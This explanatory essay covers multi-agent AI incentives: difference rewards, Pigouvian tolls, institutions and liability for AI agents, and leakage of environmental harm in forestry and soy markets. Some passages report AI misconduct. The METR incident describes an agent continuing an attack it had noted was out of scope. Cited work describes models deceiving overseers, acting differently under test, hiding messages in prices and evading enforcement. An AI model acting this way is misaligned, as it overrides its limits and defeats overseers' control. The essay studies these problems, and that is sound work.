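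Another objection is that a system that promotes people's welfare may override their choices. The fence is a mild example, since it takes away the third agent's choice of route. A farm system that predicts its neighbours would be better off with less irrigation would have a reason to reduce it for them, and OpenAI tells its models not to make that kind of private decision. One reply is to count what people can do instead of how well the system predicts they'll do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues sketch a version that rewards the system for leaving others able to use their skills, so it returns the key but doesn't decide what they should build.

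The rule that gives no credit for improvements also makes the AI meddle less, as the doll example shows. But because the rule uses the starting state as its baseline, it could again give the AI an incentive to stop other people from changing things.

### Difference rewards

If every site has its own AI system, developers can also ask how much each one adds to the whole. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, studied this problem at NASA for networks in which every router chooses where to send its traffic. Write G for the value of the whole system. Agent i's difference reward is

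Dᵢ = G(with agent i's action) − G(with that action removed)

Suppose two farms pump from the same groundwater. Pumping costs rise as the water level falls, so each unit of water is worth 12 minus the total number of units both farms pump. Farm 2 pumps 4 units. Without Farm 1, each of those units would be worth 8, for a total value of 4 × 8 = 32, so Farm 1's difference reward is the actual total value minus 32.

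| Farm 1 pumps | Farm 1's income | Farm 2's income | Total | Farm 1's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 | 27 | −5 |

A system rewarded with Farm 1's income pumps 4 units. With the difference reward it pumps 2, which is also best for the two farms together. Farm 1 can't change the 32 that is subtracted from the total, so any choice that raises its difference reward raises the total by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer prove that this holds for any system dynamics, provided the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's action.

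Rewarding every agent with G itself would also align them, but in a district with a hundred farms, every farm affects the total, so a system would struggle to learn which changes it had caused. Subtracting what the others would have produced without it removes much of this noise.

In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations, routers that minimised the cost of their own traffic had costs up to 32 percent higher than routers using an approximate difference reward. Improving the network could even raise the first group's costs. In a road example of this effect, known as Braess' paradox, six drivers each face a cost of 83. After a shortcut opens and each driver picks their own best route, each faces a cost of 92. The routers using difference rewards almost always avoided the paradox.

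The guarantee applies when one agent changes and the others don't. If both farms start at 4 units and cut back to 2 at the same time, the total is 32 again, and each then has a reason to return to 4. Difference rewards also can't prompt a change that helps only if two managers make it together, like the switch from trees to crops on neighbouring cells in Yao's planner.

### Difference rewards for language models

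Since 2025, researchers have used the same idea to train teams of language models, whose members can otherwise receive a shared reward without contributing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each of two models with the difference between the team's result and the result without that model. This often improved their mathematical reasoning, though the gains varied between models and datasets.

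Language models suit the method unusually well. As *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out, if the written record contains everything that affects what happens next, researchers can run the alternative and see how the other models would have responded. But according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), assigning credit to individual messages in this way takes more computation as the length of the record and the number of messages grow.

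Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, shows how the division of credit can affect whether a model helps another. The paper describes a game in which a model can either earn 0.35 from a small task of its own or pay a fee to discover a danger facing another model. With a partner scripted to cooperate, the discovery is worth 1 to the team, and the model receives a set share of that. If the fee is 0.10, the model gives up 0.45 by helping, and the team is 0.55 better off. A model that maximizes only its own payoff will therefore help only if its share is above 45 percent.

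GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched at rates very close to those predicted across nine fees. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9 percent of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, although it could correctly identify the choice with the higher payoff. In its explanations, it sometimes put the other model's safety first. But Fable was less generous in the full game, where its partner was not scripted, and paid for the information in only 5.6 percent of cases at a fee of 0.15. Developers therefore can't count on a model's consideration for others to make up for a narrow reward.

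A difference reward would credit the model with the full 1, so it would gain from helping at any fee below 0.65. A company can't pay every worker the team's entire profit, but a training reward is only a number, so developers can give several models full credit for the same success.

Malenfant also found that rewarding a model for the team's success can teach it to rely on a pattern that may not hold. Optimising the prompt for the team's score raised Muse Spark 1.1's success rate from 22.2 to 100 percent, but the share of cases in which it bought information fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The model had learned that the option with the highest visible value was the dangerous one. When Malenfant changed that pattern, success fell to 12.5 percent and then to zero. Malenfant's method replays matched cases with and without the purchase and credits only information that improves the result. Models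 trained this way kept buying information when the pattern changed, though the smaller ones still had trouble using the warnings they received.

In all of this work, G is the team's success at its task. Harm to anyone outside the team doesn't affect G, so a difference reward can make several models cooperate perfectly on something that hurts everyone else.

### Effects that pass through other people's responses

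Even when a developer includes outsiders in the objective, the effects on them can be hard to assess. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that orders supplies. The order affects the vendor, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and perhaps the safety of workers who use the product, although none of them agreed to let the agent act. In a total, the rival's lost sale is offset by the vendor's gain, but the danger to workers remains. The agent's share of the harm is also hard to determine, because the vendor's web page, the model and the people who authorized the agent to order all contributed.

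Effects that pass through prices are even harder to account for. Suppose a farm gives up 10 tonnes of wheat and gains 30 birds. A system whose model holds all other farms fixed counts a gain of 30. But if growers elsewhere replace 6 of those tonnes on land that loses 4 birds per tonne, the net gain is only 6. At 8 birds per tonne, the change causes a net loss of 18. A considerate system without a model of the market would make the change regardless of the losses elsewhere, and raising α₂ would only increase the value it assigns to the change.

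The published experiments mostly leave such responses out. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues have the other agents follow fixed routines. For convenience, Wolpert and Tumer ignore how one router's choice changes what other routers observe and learn. Their theory can handle responses if the calculation removes everything the agent's action influences, including other agents' reactions. But that requires knowing what those reactions are, which is hard to learn for the world wheat market because researchers can't rerun it as they can a conversation between language models.

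In the two-well example, suppose Farm 2 pursues only its own income and adjusts to whatever Farm 1 does. When Farm 1 cuts its pumping from 4 units to 2, Farm 2 increases its own from 4 to 5. This leakage cancels half the water saving, and total income rises to 35 instead of 36. Farm 2 would also have earned 35 by pumping 5 units alone, so Farm 1's difference reward is zero, the same as before the cut. The reward no longer tracks the total because the amount subtracted now depends on what Farm 1 does.

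If Farm 1's system correctly predicts the response and maximises the total, it stops pumping. Farm 2 then pumps 6 units and the total reaches 36, all of which goes to Farm 2.

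## The case for putting the wider goal in rules outside the system

The two farms that share groundwater could reach the highest total income without either system taking the other into account. Suppose a water authority charges both farms 3 for every unit they pump. Total income is highest when each farm pumps 3 units. At that level, an extra unit pumped by one farm lowers the value of each of the other farm's units by 1, so it costs the other farm 3, the same as the charge. Under this charge, a system that pursues only its own farm's income pumps 3 units, and the total is 36. Each farm earns 18 before the charge, compared with 16 when both pump freely, and the authority can return the money as a fixed yearly payment.

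People who favour outside rules of this kind think the scope of one agent's objective is the wrong thing to adjust.

### Two roads and a toll

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Drivers travel from a suburb to a railway station by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. Since the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, every driver who wants the shortest trip takes it, and every trip lasts an hour.

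With a share x on the narrow road, the average trip takes

x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers arrive in 30 minutes, and the other half still take an hour.

Selfish drivers won't split up this way. The total time spent on the narrow road is x², so extra traffic adds to it at a rate of 2x. A driver who joins bears x of that, and the other x is delay for everyone else on the road. At the best split this delay is 1/2, so the right toll is one that drivers dislike as much as half an hour's travel. They then compare x + 1/2 with 1, and traffic settles at x = 1/2. The toll achieves this without changing any driver's objective, whereas a difference reward would add the delay to others to that objective.

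The drivers on the narrow road pay as much in tolls as they save in time, so drivers gain overall only if somebody returns the money or spends it well. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) cites a proof that, if tolls count as a cost, tolls set this way bring no improvement on any network where delay rises linearly with traffic.

Considerate drivers could reach the same split if they knew how much delay they caused, but the toll's advantage is that it applies to everyone. Suppose one company runs a fifth of the cars and programs them to minimise everybody's total travel time. Its cars move to the wide road, the rest stay on the narrow one, and the average trip falls to 50.4 minutes. But the company's own passengers still travel for 60 minutes while everyone else now takes 48, so they have a reason to switch to a competitor. *Distributional AGI Safety*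 (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a similar danger in markets for AI agents, where safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so buyers may prefer agents that skip them.

### Tying yield to habitat

Governments and buyers can change what pays on farmland too. *How can higher-yield farming help to spare nature?* (Phalan, Green and colleagues, 2016) describes four ways to link higher yields to habitat protection, with a real example of each.

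Zoning limits where farms can expand, which gives growers a reason to get more from the land they have. After Costa Rica closed its forests to farming, clearing of mature forest halved. Export farming shifted from cattle towards high-yielding pineapples and bananas, and beef production fell for a time. Zoning does not itself raise yields, so ranchers in other countries may have supplied the missing beef.

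Payments can come with conditions. In the Spiti Valley in the Indian Himalayas, herders set land aside for the wild animals that snow leopards eat. In return they receive money and help protecting their livestock, and they organise insurance against losses. Within four years snow leopards were taking two-thirds less livestock, and herders had stopped killing the leopards. Whoever pays for such a scheme has to watch for people who secretly break the conditions, or who accept money for land they would have left alone anyway. The price also rises as farming improves. Phalan told the University of Cambridge that farmers who earn more from a hectare will charge more to give it up.

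Certification works through the buyer. Farmers in the Ibis rice scheme in northern Cambodia get technical help and a higher price for their rice in exchange for following a village plan that protects habitat. If one farmer seriously breaches the plan, the whole village could lose its benefits, so neighbours have a reason to monitor each other.

The remaining method is to direct better technology to some places and not others. In the Philippine province of Palawan, irrigation allowed lowland rice farmers to grow two crops a year instead of one, and they hired upland farmers to help with the extra work. The upland farmers spent part of their wages on fertiliser, harvested more from their existing fields and had less need to clear forest. Deforestation in the uplands halved, although the irrigation scheme did not require the upland farmers to protect any forest. The lack of such a rule is also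 the method's weakness, because clearing will pay again if wages fall or upland crops become more profitable.

Phalan and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations and acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested the methods. They expected combining them to work best. Brazil combined reserves and legal limits on clearing private land with subsidised loans for improving worn-out pasture. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell steeply after 2004 while farm output kept growing, even though many landowners broke the forest law. In 2016 the researchers thought it was too early to say whether this would last.

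### Institutions for AI agents

In the case of AI, the argument begins with the claim that agents that each perform well can together produce a bad result. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to guarantee their own users a table. Restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices to match the apparent demand. Each system has done its task well, but hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty.

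The example is a weaker argument against wide objectives than it seems, because those systems counted only their own users, and a system that gave some weight to other diners would have made fewer phantom bookings. Trivedi and colleagues have a better argument against a system that tries to predict how everyone will respond, as a farm system with a wide objective would need to do for the wheat market. There are no past data on how people react to a system that has never existed. People may change their behaviour if they know a system is predicting it, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to model. Even a system that could predict them all would be settling disagreements about values by itself, with no procedure for the people affected to object.

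Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that alignment "does not generally compose". Aligned systems can form a harmful group, and an aligned group can still do harm once people and institutions react to it.

If so, designers need to work on the setting in which agents act. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) want researchers to spend less effort looking for prompts and training that make an agent comply, and more looking for environments in which complying is its best choice. They propose a public map of rules that sets out who may do what, which actions carry penalties, and how overseers record and review the evidence. In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models running simulated firms. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent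 with enforced sanctions, while a written ban in the prompt made no reliable difference.

Tomašev and colleagues propose charges much like Pigou's toll. Suppose many agents search a shared database, and one agent fills it with near-copies of existing entries. Everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate. The database could charge for each new entry according to how closely it resembles existing ones, so that an entry 95 percent redundant would cost a lot and a new, verifiable fact very little. An agent that optimizes only for its own budget would then stop adding copies. Tomašev and colleagues admit that redundancy is sometimes useful, so each charge needs its own measure of what information is worth.

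A toll works only if someone can see which road a driver takes. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) consider the case where nobody can. In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent and can't fully observe what the agent knows or does. Rauba and colleagues argue that an AI system handing out subtasks to other AI systems is in the same position, because it doesn't see everything those systems have read, can't interpret their internal workings and may not receive their reasoning.

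They illustrate the remedy with a gold mine. A good result brings the employer $2,000 and a poor one $500. The chance of a good result is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if the miner slacks. On a fixed wage the miner slacks, so the employer pays nothing and expects a profit of $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a good result, working hard raises the miner's expected pay from about $33 to $67. If that is enough to make the effort worthwhile, the employer's expected profit rises to about $1,433, without the employer having to watch the miner or the miner having to care about the employer's profit.

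The example relies on a result that the employer can see and connect to one worker. Unlike gold, wildlife on distant land fits this condition poorly, because it depends on thousands of farms. The example also assumes that the agent wants the bonus. Rauba and colleagues point to experiments in which language models pursued goals nobody had given them, but it is less clear what payment such a model would work for.

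### Finding someone to hold liable

Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it afterwards, so a regulator does not have to set a price on every action beforehand. But a court first needs to know who caused the harm. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) treats monitoring as insufficient because even a perfectly detailed record of what an anonymous agent did can leave a court without a defendant.

 

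*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how hard this could become. In its story, someone in 2030 lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and recruit small, cheap agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the link between the two networks.

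Arbel and colleagues say the law needs two kinds of identification. One ties each action to a human who can answer for it. The other picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. They propose a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property and be sued, and it could act only with its own digital certificate. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the agents in charge would avoid harms that might cost the company its assets, even if they didn't care about the law.

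*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) notes that when harm comes from the way several agents interact, no one has manufactured the combination. Displaced effects raise a similar problem. A chemist may be able to trace fertiliser in a stream to one farm, but no court could trace a ploughed pasture overseas to the wheat that one farm stopped growing. Liability therefore suits run-off better than it suits effects that pass through prices. Those effects need charges or land-use rules where the ploughing happens.

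### Gaps, delays and evasion

Rules usually cover only part of the system. If 80 percent of the drivers are exempt from the toll, the average trip takes 50.4 minutes, the same as when a fifth of the cars were considerate, so the toll loses its advantage when it covers no more of the traffic than considerate drivers make up. Exempting up to half the drivers does no harm, because the others adjust. On farmland, partial coverage can also push production onto land the policy doesn't cover, by an amount that depends on the policy's share of the market.

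*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how control weakens as agents operate outside the organisation that runs them. An organisation can govern all of its own agents, but in a shared marketplace it depends on rules agreed with others, and on the open internet there may be no central authority. Tomašev and colleagues would keep agents inside controlled markets, where entry requires an identity tied to a legal owner. They concede that such a market is valuable because it affects the world outside, and that every channel to the outside is also a way for harm to spread.

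Speed is another difficulty. Trivedi and colleagues observe that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws and customs take months or years to change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the law must assign responsibility as fast as agents act, which existing procedures can't do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest automating part of the enforcement with circuit breakers that raise charges, slow agents down or halt trading when activity passes a danger level. These can give people more time, but people still have to decide what the new rule should be.

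Regulators can also look for rules that need less updating. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that a toll of 1/2 on Pigou's narrow road gives the best result at any level of traffic. If planners expect only a quarter of the actual traffic and set the toll at 1/4, the average trip takes 48.75 minutes, which still achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. But a badly set toll can make trips longer on other networks. On a network like the one in Braess' paradox, tolls designed for full traffic lengthen each trip from 60 to 75 minutes when only half the drivers turn up, even though those drivers would have chosen the best routes with no toll. That network also has a toll that works at every level of traffic, but Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that such tolls are guaranteed to exist only when delays follow a particular family of formulas.

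The third worry is that capable agents will find gaps in the rules. Pierucci and colleagues cite models that deceive their overseers, behave differently under test and could hide messages in ordinary prices. They therefore assume that agents will try to evade the rules, and they base penalties on evidence of what agents do. Tomašev and colleagues would also make agents deposit money before risky tasks and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. An AI judge might have to decide whether an agent had met its contract, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that other agents could try to manipulate the judge.

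Enforcing rules well doesn't ensure that they serve a good purpose. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that institutions can make a group of agents more effective without directing it towards a desirable goal. Someone has to set the charges and limits, and the people with the most to lose may influence that decision. Phalan and colleagues say that powerful interests weakened the environmental rules in Europe's Common Agricultural Policy.

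### Why the agents still matter

A driver who dodges the toll on the narrow road saves the equivalent of half an hour. If cameras catch one dodger in ten, the fine has to be worth more than five hours to deter a purely selfish driver. If a clever agent cuts its chance of being caught to one in a thousand, the fine has to be worth more than 500 hours. At some point the required fine exceeds what the offender owns, and raising it further adds no deterrence. An agent that can disable the camera, or persuade the council to abolish the toll, also has a reason to do so.

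AI agents have already exceeded limits they had identified. Großmann cites a 2026 investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore require each agent to be aligned and interruptible before it enters the market, and they say the market's rules depend on this. Großmann likewise wants institutions to work alongside technical alignment. In this arrangement, the farm system has to stay within its water quota even on a night when the meter is broken, report what it pumped, and let others write the quota, but it doesn't have to value skylarks or forecast the price of wheat.

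## How much harm moves when one place is restrained

Whoever writes the rules for a farm's AI system has to consider the price of wheat, even if the system never forecasts it, because other growers may replace what the farm stops growing. Economists and ecologists have estimated this leakage for logging limits, soy boycotts, nature reserves and carbon markets, and their estimates range from below zero to above 90 percent.

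### How harm moves

In the 2025 *Science* essay *Time to fix the biodiversity leak*, Balmford, Ball and colleagues distinguish activity-shifting leakage from market leakage. In activity-shifting leakage, people affected by a restriction do the same thing elsewhere. For instance, a rancher who loses grazing to a new reserve clears forest in the next valley. In market leakage, the restriction lowers output, the price rises, and other producers expand. These producers may live in another country and be unaware of the reserve.

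Researchers who want to find leakage therefore have to know how the pressure to clear land spreads. *Treatment Geometry and Causal Identification with Earth Observation Data* (2026), a paper on studies that use satellite images, points out that distance from a reserve's boundary is a poor guide by itself. If the pressure spreads through the local land market, researchers need to check nearby properties. If it spreads through the price of beef or soy, the extra clearing could be anywhere that sells to the same buyers.

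A reserve can also reduce forest clearing outside its borders. It may bring rangers, tourists or new attitudes to the area, or convince landowners that the government won't tolerate clearing. Leakage is then negative, meaning the total benefit is larger than the benefit inside the reserve.

### A formula for market leakage

Market leakage depends on how strongly people respond to a change in price, which economists measure with elasticities. If other growers have a supply elasticity of e, they raise their output by e percent when the price rises by 1 percent. If buyers have a demand elasticity of d, they cut their purchases by d percent. (Economists usually write demand elasticities as negative numbers, and d leaves out the minus sign.)

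Suppose one place withholds an amount q, other growers supply an amount Q, and the price rises by a fraction x. Other growers then add eQx to their output. Buyers used to buy Q + q, and they cut this by d(Q + q)x. The price stops rising when these responses together make up for the missing amount:

q = eQx + d(Q + q)x

Leakage is the share of q that other growers replace:

L = eQx / q = e / (e + d(1 + q/Q))

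If q is tiny compared with Q, this becomes

L = e / (e + d)

Suppose other growers supply a million tonnes of wheat and one farm withholds 10 tonnes. With a supply elasticity of 0.8 and a demand elasticity of 0.2, the price rises by 0.001 percent. That is too small to notice, but across a million tonnes it leads other growers to supply 8 more tonnes. Buyers do without the other 2, so leakage is 80 percent. With a supply elasticity of 0.3 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, other growers add 3.75 tonnes and buyers do without 6.25, so leakage is 37.5 percent.

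Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, derive a version of this formula for forests and conclude that a smaller restriction leaks more in proportion to its size, because q/Q is smaller. Even restraining a single farm can therefore cause leakage. If the restrained growers had supplied as much as everyone else put together, leakage in the first case would be about 67 percent instead of 80. Murray and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that a reserve in a small exporting country can cause considerable leakage. Such a country can't noticeably move the world price, so its own loggers have no new reason to cut more trees, but the replacement timber comes from abroad, where there is plenty of it.

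The short formula assumes that the restricted amount is a tiny part of the market, that everyone trades at one price, and that buyers regard the goods as interchangeable. It also assumes that producers have time to respond and that their elasticity stays the same over the range of prices in question. It ignores other markets, such as the market for farmland. Because it counts tonnes, it gives the displaced harm only if each tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from.

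Buyers don't always treat goods as interchangeable. If only half of the demand for the withheld timber shifts to other forests, leakage in the first case falls from 80 to 40 percent. But Murray and colleagues warn against assuming that restricting the harvest of a rare product can't cause leakage. Mahogany has few close substitutes, but it grows in many places, so buyers who lose one site in Bolivia can look elsewhere in Bolivia or in Brazil. They will also pay more for mahogany rather than switch to another wood, which encourages more logging.

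Without the assumption of equal damage, leakage in harm equals L times the harm per tonne on the replacement land, divided by the harm per tonne avoided on the restrained land. In the earlier wheat example, the farm gained 3 birds for each tonne it gave up, and growers elsewhere replaced 6 of the 10 tonnes. If the replacement land loses 4 birds per tonne, leakage is 60 percent in wheat but 80 percent in birds. If it loses 8, leakage in birds is 160 percent, and anything above 100 percent means that the restraint did net harm.

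### Logging in the Pacific Northwest

The best-known case of heavy leakage began in the late 1980s, when the US government began restricting logging in the old-growth national forests of the Pacific Northwest, largely to protect endangered species. Over ten years, the harvest from public land there fell by about 85 percent. In *Federal timber restrictions, interregional spillovers, and the impact on US softwood markets*, Wear and Murray (2004) simulated the effects with a statistical model of the softwood market and found that the restrictions raised lumber prices by roughly 15 percent in the mid-1990s. Consumers lost, while timber and lumber producers in the southern United States and Canada gained.

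Murray and colleagues turned these results into leakage rates for 1990 to 1995, when the restrictions removed an average of 2.1 billion board feet a year. (A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick.)

| Where other owners logged more | Extra logging, million board feet a year | Leakage if the count includes everything down to this row |
|---|---|---|
| Private land in the western US | 895 | 43% |
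| Southern US | 300 | 58% |
| Canada | 550 | 84% |

In total, other forests supplied about 1.7 billion extra board feet. (The percentages don't quite match the rounded volumes.) An agency responsible only for western forests would have correctly found that a little under half of the reduction had leaked within its region.

With the elasticities from Wear and Murray's model, 0.46 for supply and 0.06 for demand, Murray and colleagues' formula predicts leakage of 87 percent. That is close to the 84 percent estimate, but both figures rely on the same model, so neither independently confirms the other. The formula does show that leakage was so high because American builders kept buying nearly as much wood when it cost more.

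The 84 percent refers to wood, but people have often read it as a figure for something else, such as carbon. When a policy brief used it to argue that California was underestimating carbon leakage from forest projects, Murray (2019) wrote to the state's legislators to object. Forests in the Northwest hold more carbon than forests in the South, where much of the extra logging took place, so a smaller share of the carbon moved than of the timber. Higher timber prices also give landowners a reason to plant trees or to keep forest rather than farm the land. Allowing for both effects, Murray put carbon leakage from preventing deforestation in the Northwest at under 10 percent.

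That figure comes from a model of American farming and forestry that Murray and colleagues ran many times, each time with a different policy. When they protected about 100,000 acres of old forest in the Northwest from logging, 16 percent of the carbon benefit leaked. When they protected about 660,000 acres in the south-central states, 68 percent leaked, partly because some of the logging moved to the carbon-rich Northwest. In the Lake States of the upper Midwest, over 90 percent leaked when they prevented forest from becoming farmland and also banned logging there. In the Corn Belt, a version that allowed logging gave slightly negative leakage (−4.4 percent), which is too small to support a firm conclusion. The model's regions are all American, so its carbon figures probably miss most of the effect in Canada, where almost a third of the extra logging took place.

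Later work on the world's forests supports the distinction between wood and carbon. Daigneault, Sohngen and colleagues (2025), in *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry*, found that harvest leakage is nearly always positive but is a poor stand-in for carbon leakage, which can be negative. Earlier slides by Daigneault (2024) suggested that, for projects at roughly their current scale, carbon leakage is 15 to 35 percent when harvests are postponed and −15 to −10 percent when forests are permanently protected. The Nature Conservancy's *Forest Carbon Projects May Help More Than We Thought* attributes the better result for permanent protection to stronger market signals, which encourage other owners to conserve their forests or manage them better. The Nature Conservancy led the study and wants more investment in such projects. The negative figures also depend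 on how owners respond over many years, which is harder to check than how much they log now.

Murray and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays American farmers to stop cultivating environmentally sensitive land. In that study, farmers brought about 20 acres of other land into production for every 100 acres they retired, but this cancelled only 9 to 14 percent of the environmental benefit.

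### Soy in Brazil

In the Amazon Soy Moratorium, large trading companies agreed to buy soybeans only from land that farmers had cleared long before. In *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, Villoria, Garrett and colleagues used a model of world trade and land use to compare Brazil with and without this policy from 2011 to 2016, and to simulate wider versions of it. In their main scenarios, farmers in a municipality could not clear forest for crops if companies that followed the policy bought at least 75 percent of its soy.

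| Policy | Share of Brazil's forest under the restriction | Clearing avoided there, hectares | Clearing avoided in Brazil after leakage, hectares | Leakage within Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium | 10% | 409,000 | 194,000 | 53% |
| Moratorium plus companies' worldwide pledges | 13% | 576,000 | 306,000 | 47% |
| Moratorium plus all companies that export to the EU | 15% | 739,000 | 419,000 | 43% |

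Villoria and colleagues put leakage within Brazil at 43 to 50 percent. Under the Moratorium alone, about half of the displaced clearing moved to unrestricted parts of the Amazon, and most of the rest moved to the Cerrado, the savanna to the south and east. Leakage fell as the restriction covered more forest, although even the widest policy did not cover 85 percent of Brazil's forest.

Only about 3 percent of the avoided clearing moved abroad. Brazil competes mainly with the United States for Chinese buyers, and in the model American farmers replaced much of the soy by growing more on existing farmland. Bolivia and Paraguay, which have a lot of forest left to clear, sell mostly to Europe and hardly responded. Villoria and colleagues caution that American farmers might still have ploughed some prairie or drained some wetland, which a count of forest would miss. They also don't expect the result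 to hold for palm oil. Oil palms need the same climate as tropical rainforest, so replacement palm oil is much more likely to come from cleared forest.

A recent preprint covers far more of the world with a less direct method. Its first version, *Global deforestation rates deviate from a profit-oriented baseline* (Knoke, Cueva and colleagues, 2025), simulated 28 countries that account for 87 percent of global deforestation. In the simulation, land managers decided how much forest to clear based only on the profits they expected from farming, with no conservation policy to stop them. The difference between the simulated clearing and the clearing that satellites recorded gives an estimate of how much conservation achieved. The revised version, *Measuring the deforestation that did not happen*, found that reductions in some countries went along with extra clearing in others, and concluded that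 this leakage had offset 43 percent of the reductions.

That figure is close to the Brazilian one, but the evidence behind it is weaker, because clearing can fall in one country and rise in another without the two being connected. The first version gave other possible reasons why some countries cleared more than farm profits would predict, including subsistence farming in Africa and election promises in Asia. If reasons like these explain part of the extra clearing, the true leakage is lower.

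### Around the edges of reserves and forest projects

Researchers who look at the land just outside a protected forest often find little leakage. REDD+ projects earn carbon credits by keeping tropical forest standing. In *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, Guizar Coutiño, Jones and colleagues studied 40 of these projects in nine countries. They compared sample points inside each project with points elsewhere in the same country and habitat type, matched on elevation, slope, and distance from towns and recent clearing. The projects cut deforestation by an average of 47 percent in their first five years.

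Guizar Coutiño and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing deforestation within 10 kilometres of each project before and after it began. Over five years, it rose significantly around three projects and fell around two. Among the projects that had run for at least eight years, it rose around one and fell around four. This is good evidence against a widespread shift of clearing into neighbouring forest. It is weaker evidence against smaller shifts, because the projects together saved only about 0.8 percent of their area in five years, and a similar loss spread around their edges could easily go unnoticed. The researchers did not try to measure leakage through international markets. An earlier analysis of the Brazilian projects, using a different comparison, found that most of them had not reduced deforestation at all. If that is right, those projects had little clearing to displace.

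In the Gran Chaco, a region of dry woodland in parts of Argentina, Paraguay and Bolivia, protection seems to have spread. According to *Only one-third of protected areas in the Chaco effectively curb woodland loss*, only about 34 percent of protected areas there slowed woodland loss inside their boundaries. Leakage was rare, and many reserves also reduced woodland loss around them. The Conservation Biogeography Lab (2025), the research group behind the study, adds that most of the effective reserves did this. A reserve that doesn't stop anyone from clearing trees has no clearing to push elsewhere, so the result would have been much less encouraging if leakage had been rare only because most reserves had failed.

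*Deforestation leakage undermines conservation value of tropical and subtropical forest protected areas* (2020), a larger and more worrying study, compares 120 protected areas in America, Africa and Asia with the land around them and with similar unprotected land elsewhere. In 55 cases, the surrounding land lost forest faster than both the protected area and the comparison land, which suggests leakage. In 43 of those 55, the forest saved inside the protected area did not make up for the extra loss within 10 kilometres. In 50 of the 55, the surrounding land was also harder to replace as habitat for threatened species than the protected area itself.

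A pattern like this can't prove that a reserve caused the extra clearing around it. People might have cleared the surrounding land faster anyway, for reasons that the comparison land didn't share. Balmford and colleagues make the same point about a study of 423 East African protected areas. Forest loss around them was often above the regional average, especially around national parks that had slowed clearing inside, but it is hard to say how much of this the parks caused. In the larger study, 65 of the 120 areas did not show the pattern, so that study doesn't contradict the finding that many reserves displace little clearing onto neighbouring land.

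Planting trees on farmland can displace farming, much as protecting forest does. Silva and Nunes (2025), in *Leakage Effects from Reforestation*, followed municipalities in the Brazilian Amazon from 2000 to 2023 to test whether an increase in tree plantations led to more loss of natural vegetation in the municipalities around them. After controlling for factors such as beef prices, rainfall and the enforcement of forest law, they estimated leakage of 12 percent. Much of it occurred more than 10 kilometres away, and it reached up to 150 kilometres and lasted up to two years.

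The low figure of 12 percent may not apply to all reforestation. Silva and Nunes used plantations as a proxy for reforestation, and plantations, many of them commercial, cover only about 630,000 hectares in the Amazon states, compared with over 60 million hectares of pasture. Some of that pasture is so degraded that ranchers would lose little by giving it up. A much larger programme that took productive grazing land would probably displace more cattle. Their method also mainly captures effects on nearby municipalities, so the figure leaves out any increase in cattle ranching elsewhere in the world in response.

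### Restoring land in Brazil and in Britain

A local success can therefore keep almost all its value or do net harm, depending on where production moves. The *Science* essay by Balmford and colleagues illustrates this with two imaginary projects. One restores 1,000 square kilometres of Brazilian soy fields to natural habitat, and the other does the same to British fields of wheat, barley and oilseed rape.

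For each project, they estimated how much the restored habitat would lower the extinction risk of local species. They then assumed that other countries would replace the entire lost harvest at their current yields. Countries that already compete with Brazil, mainly Argentina, the United States, Paraguay, Uruguay and China, would replace the soy in proportion to their present trade. Britain would import more from its existing suppliers. They used production and trade data to estimate the extra extinction risk in each of those countries.

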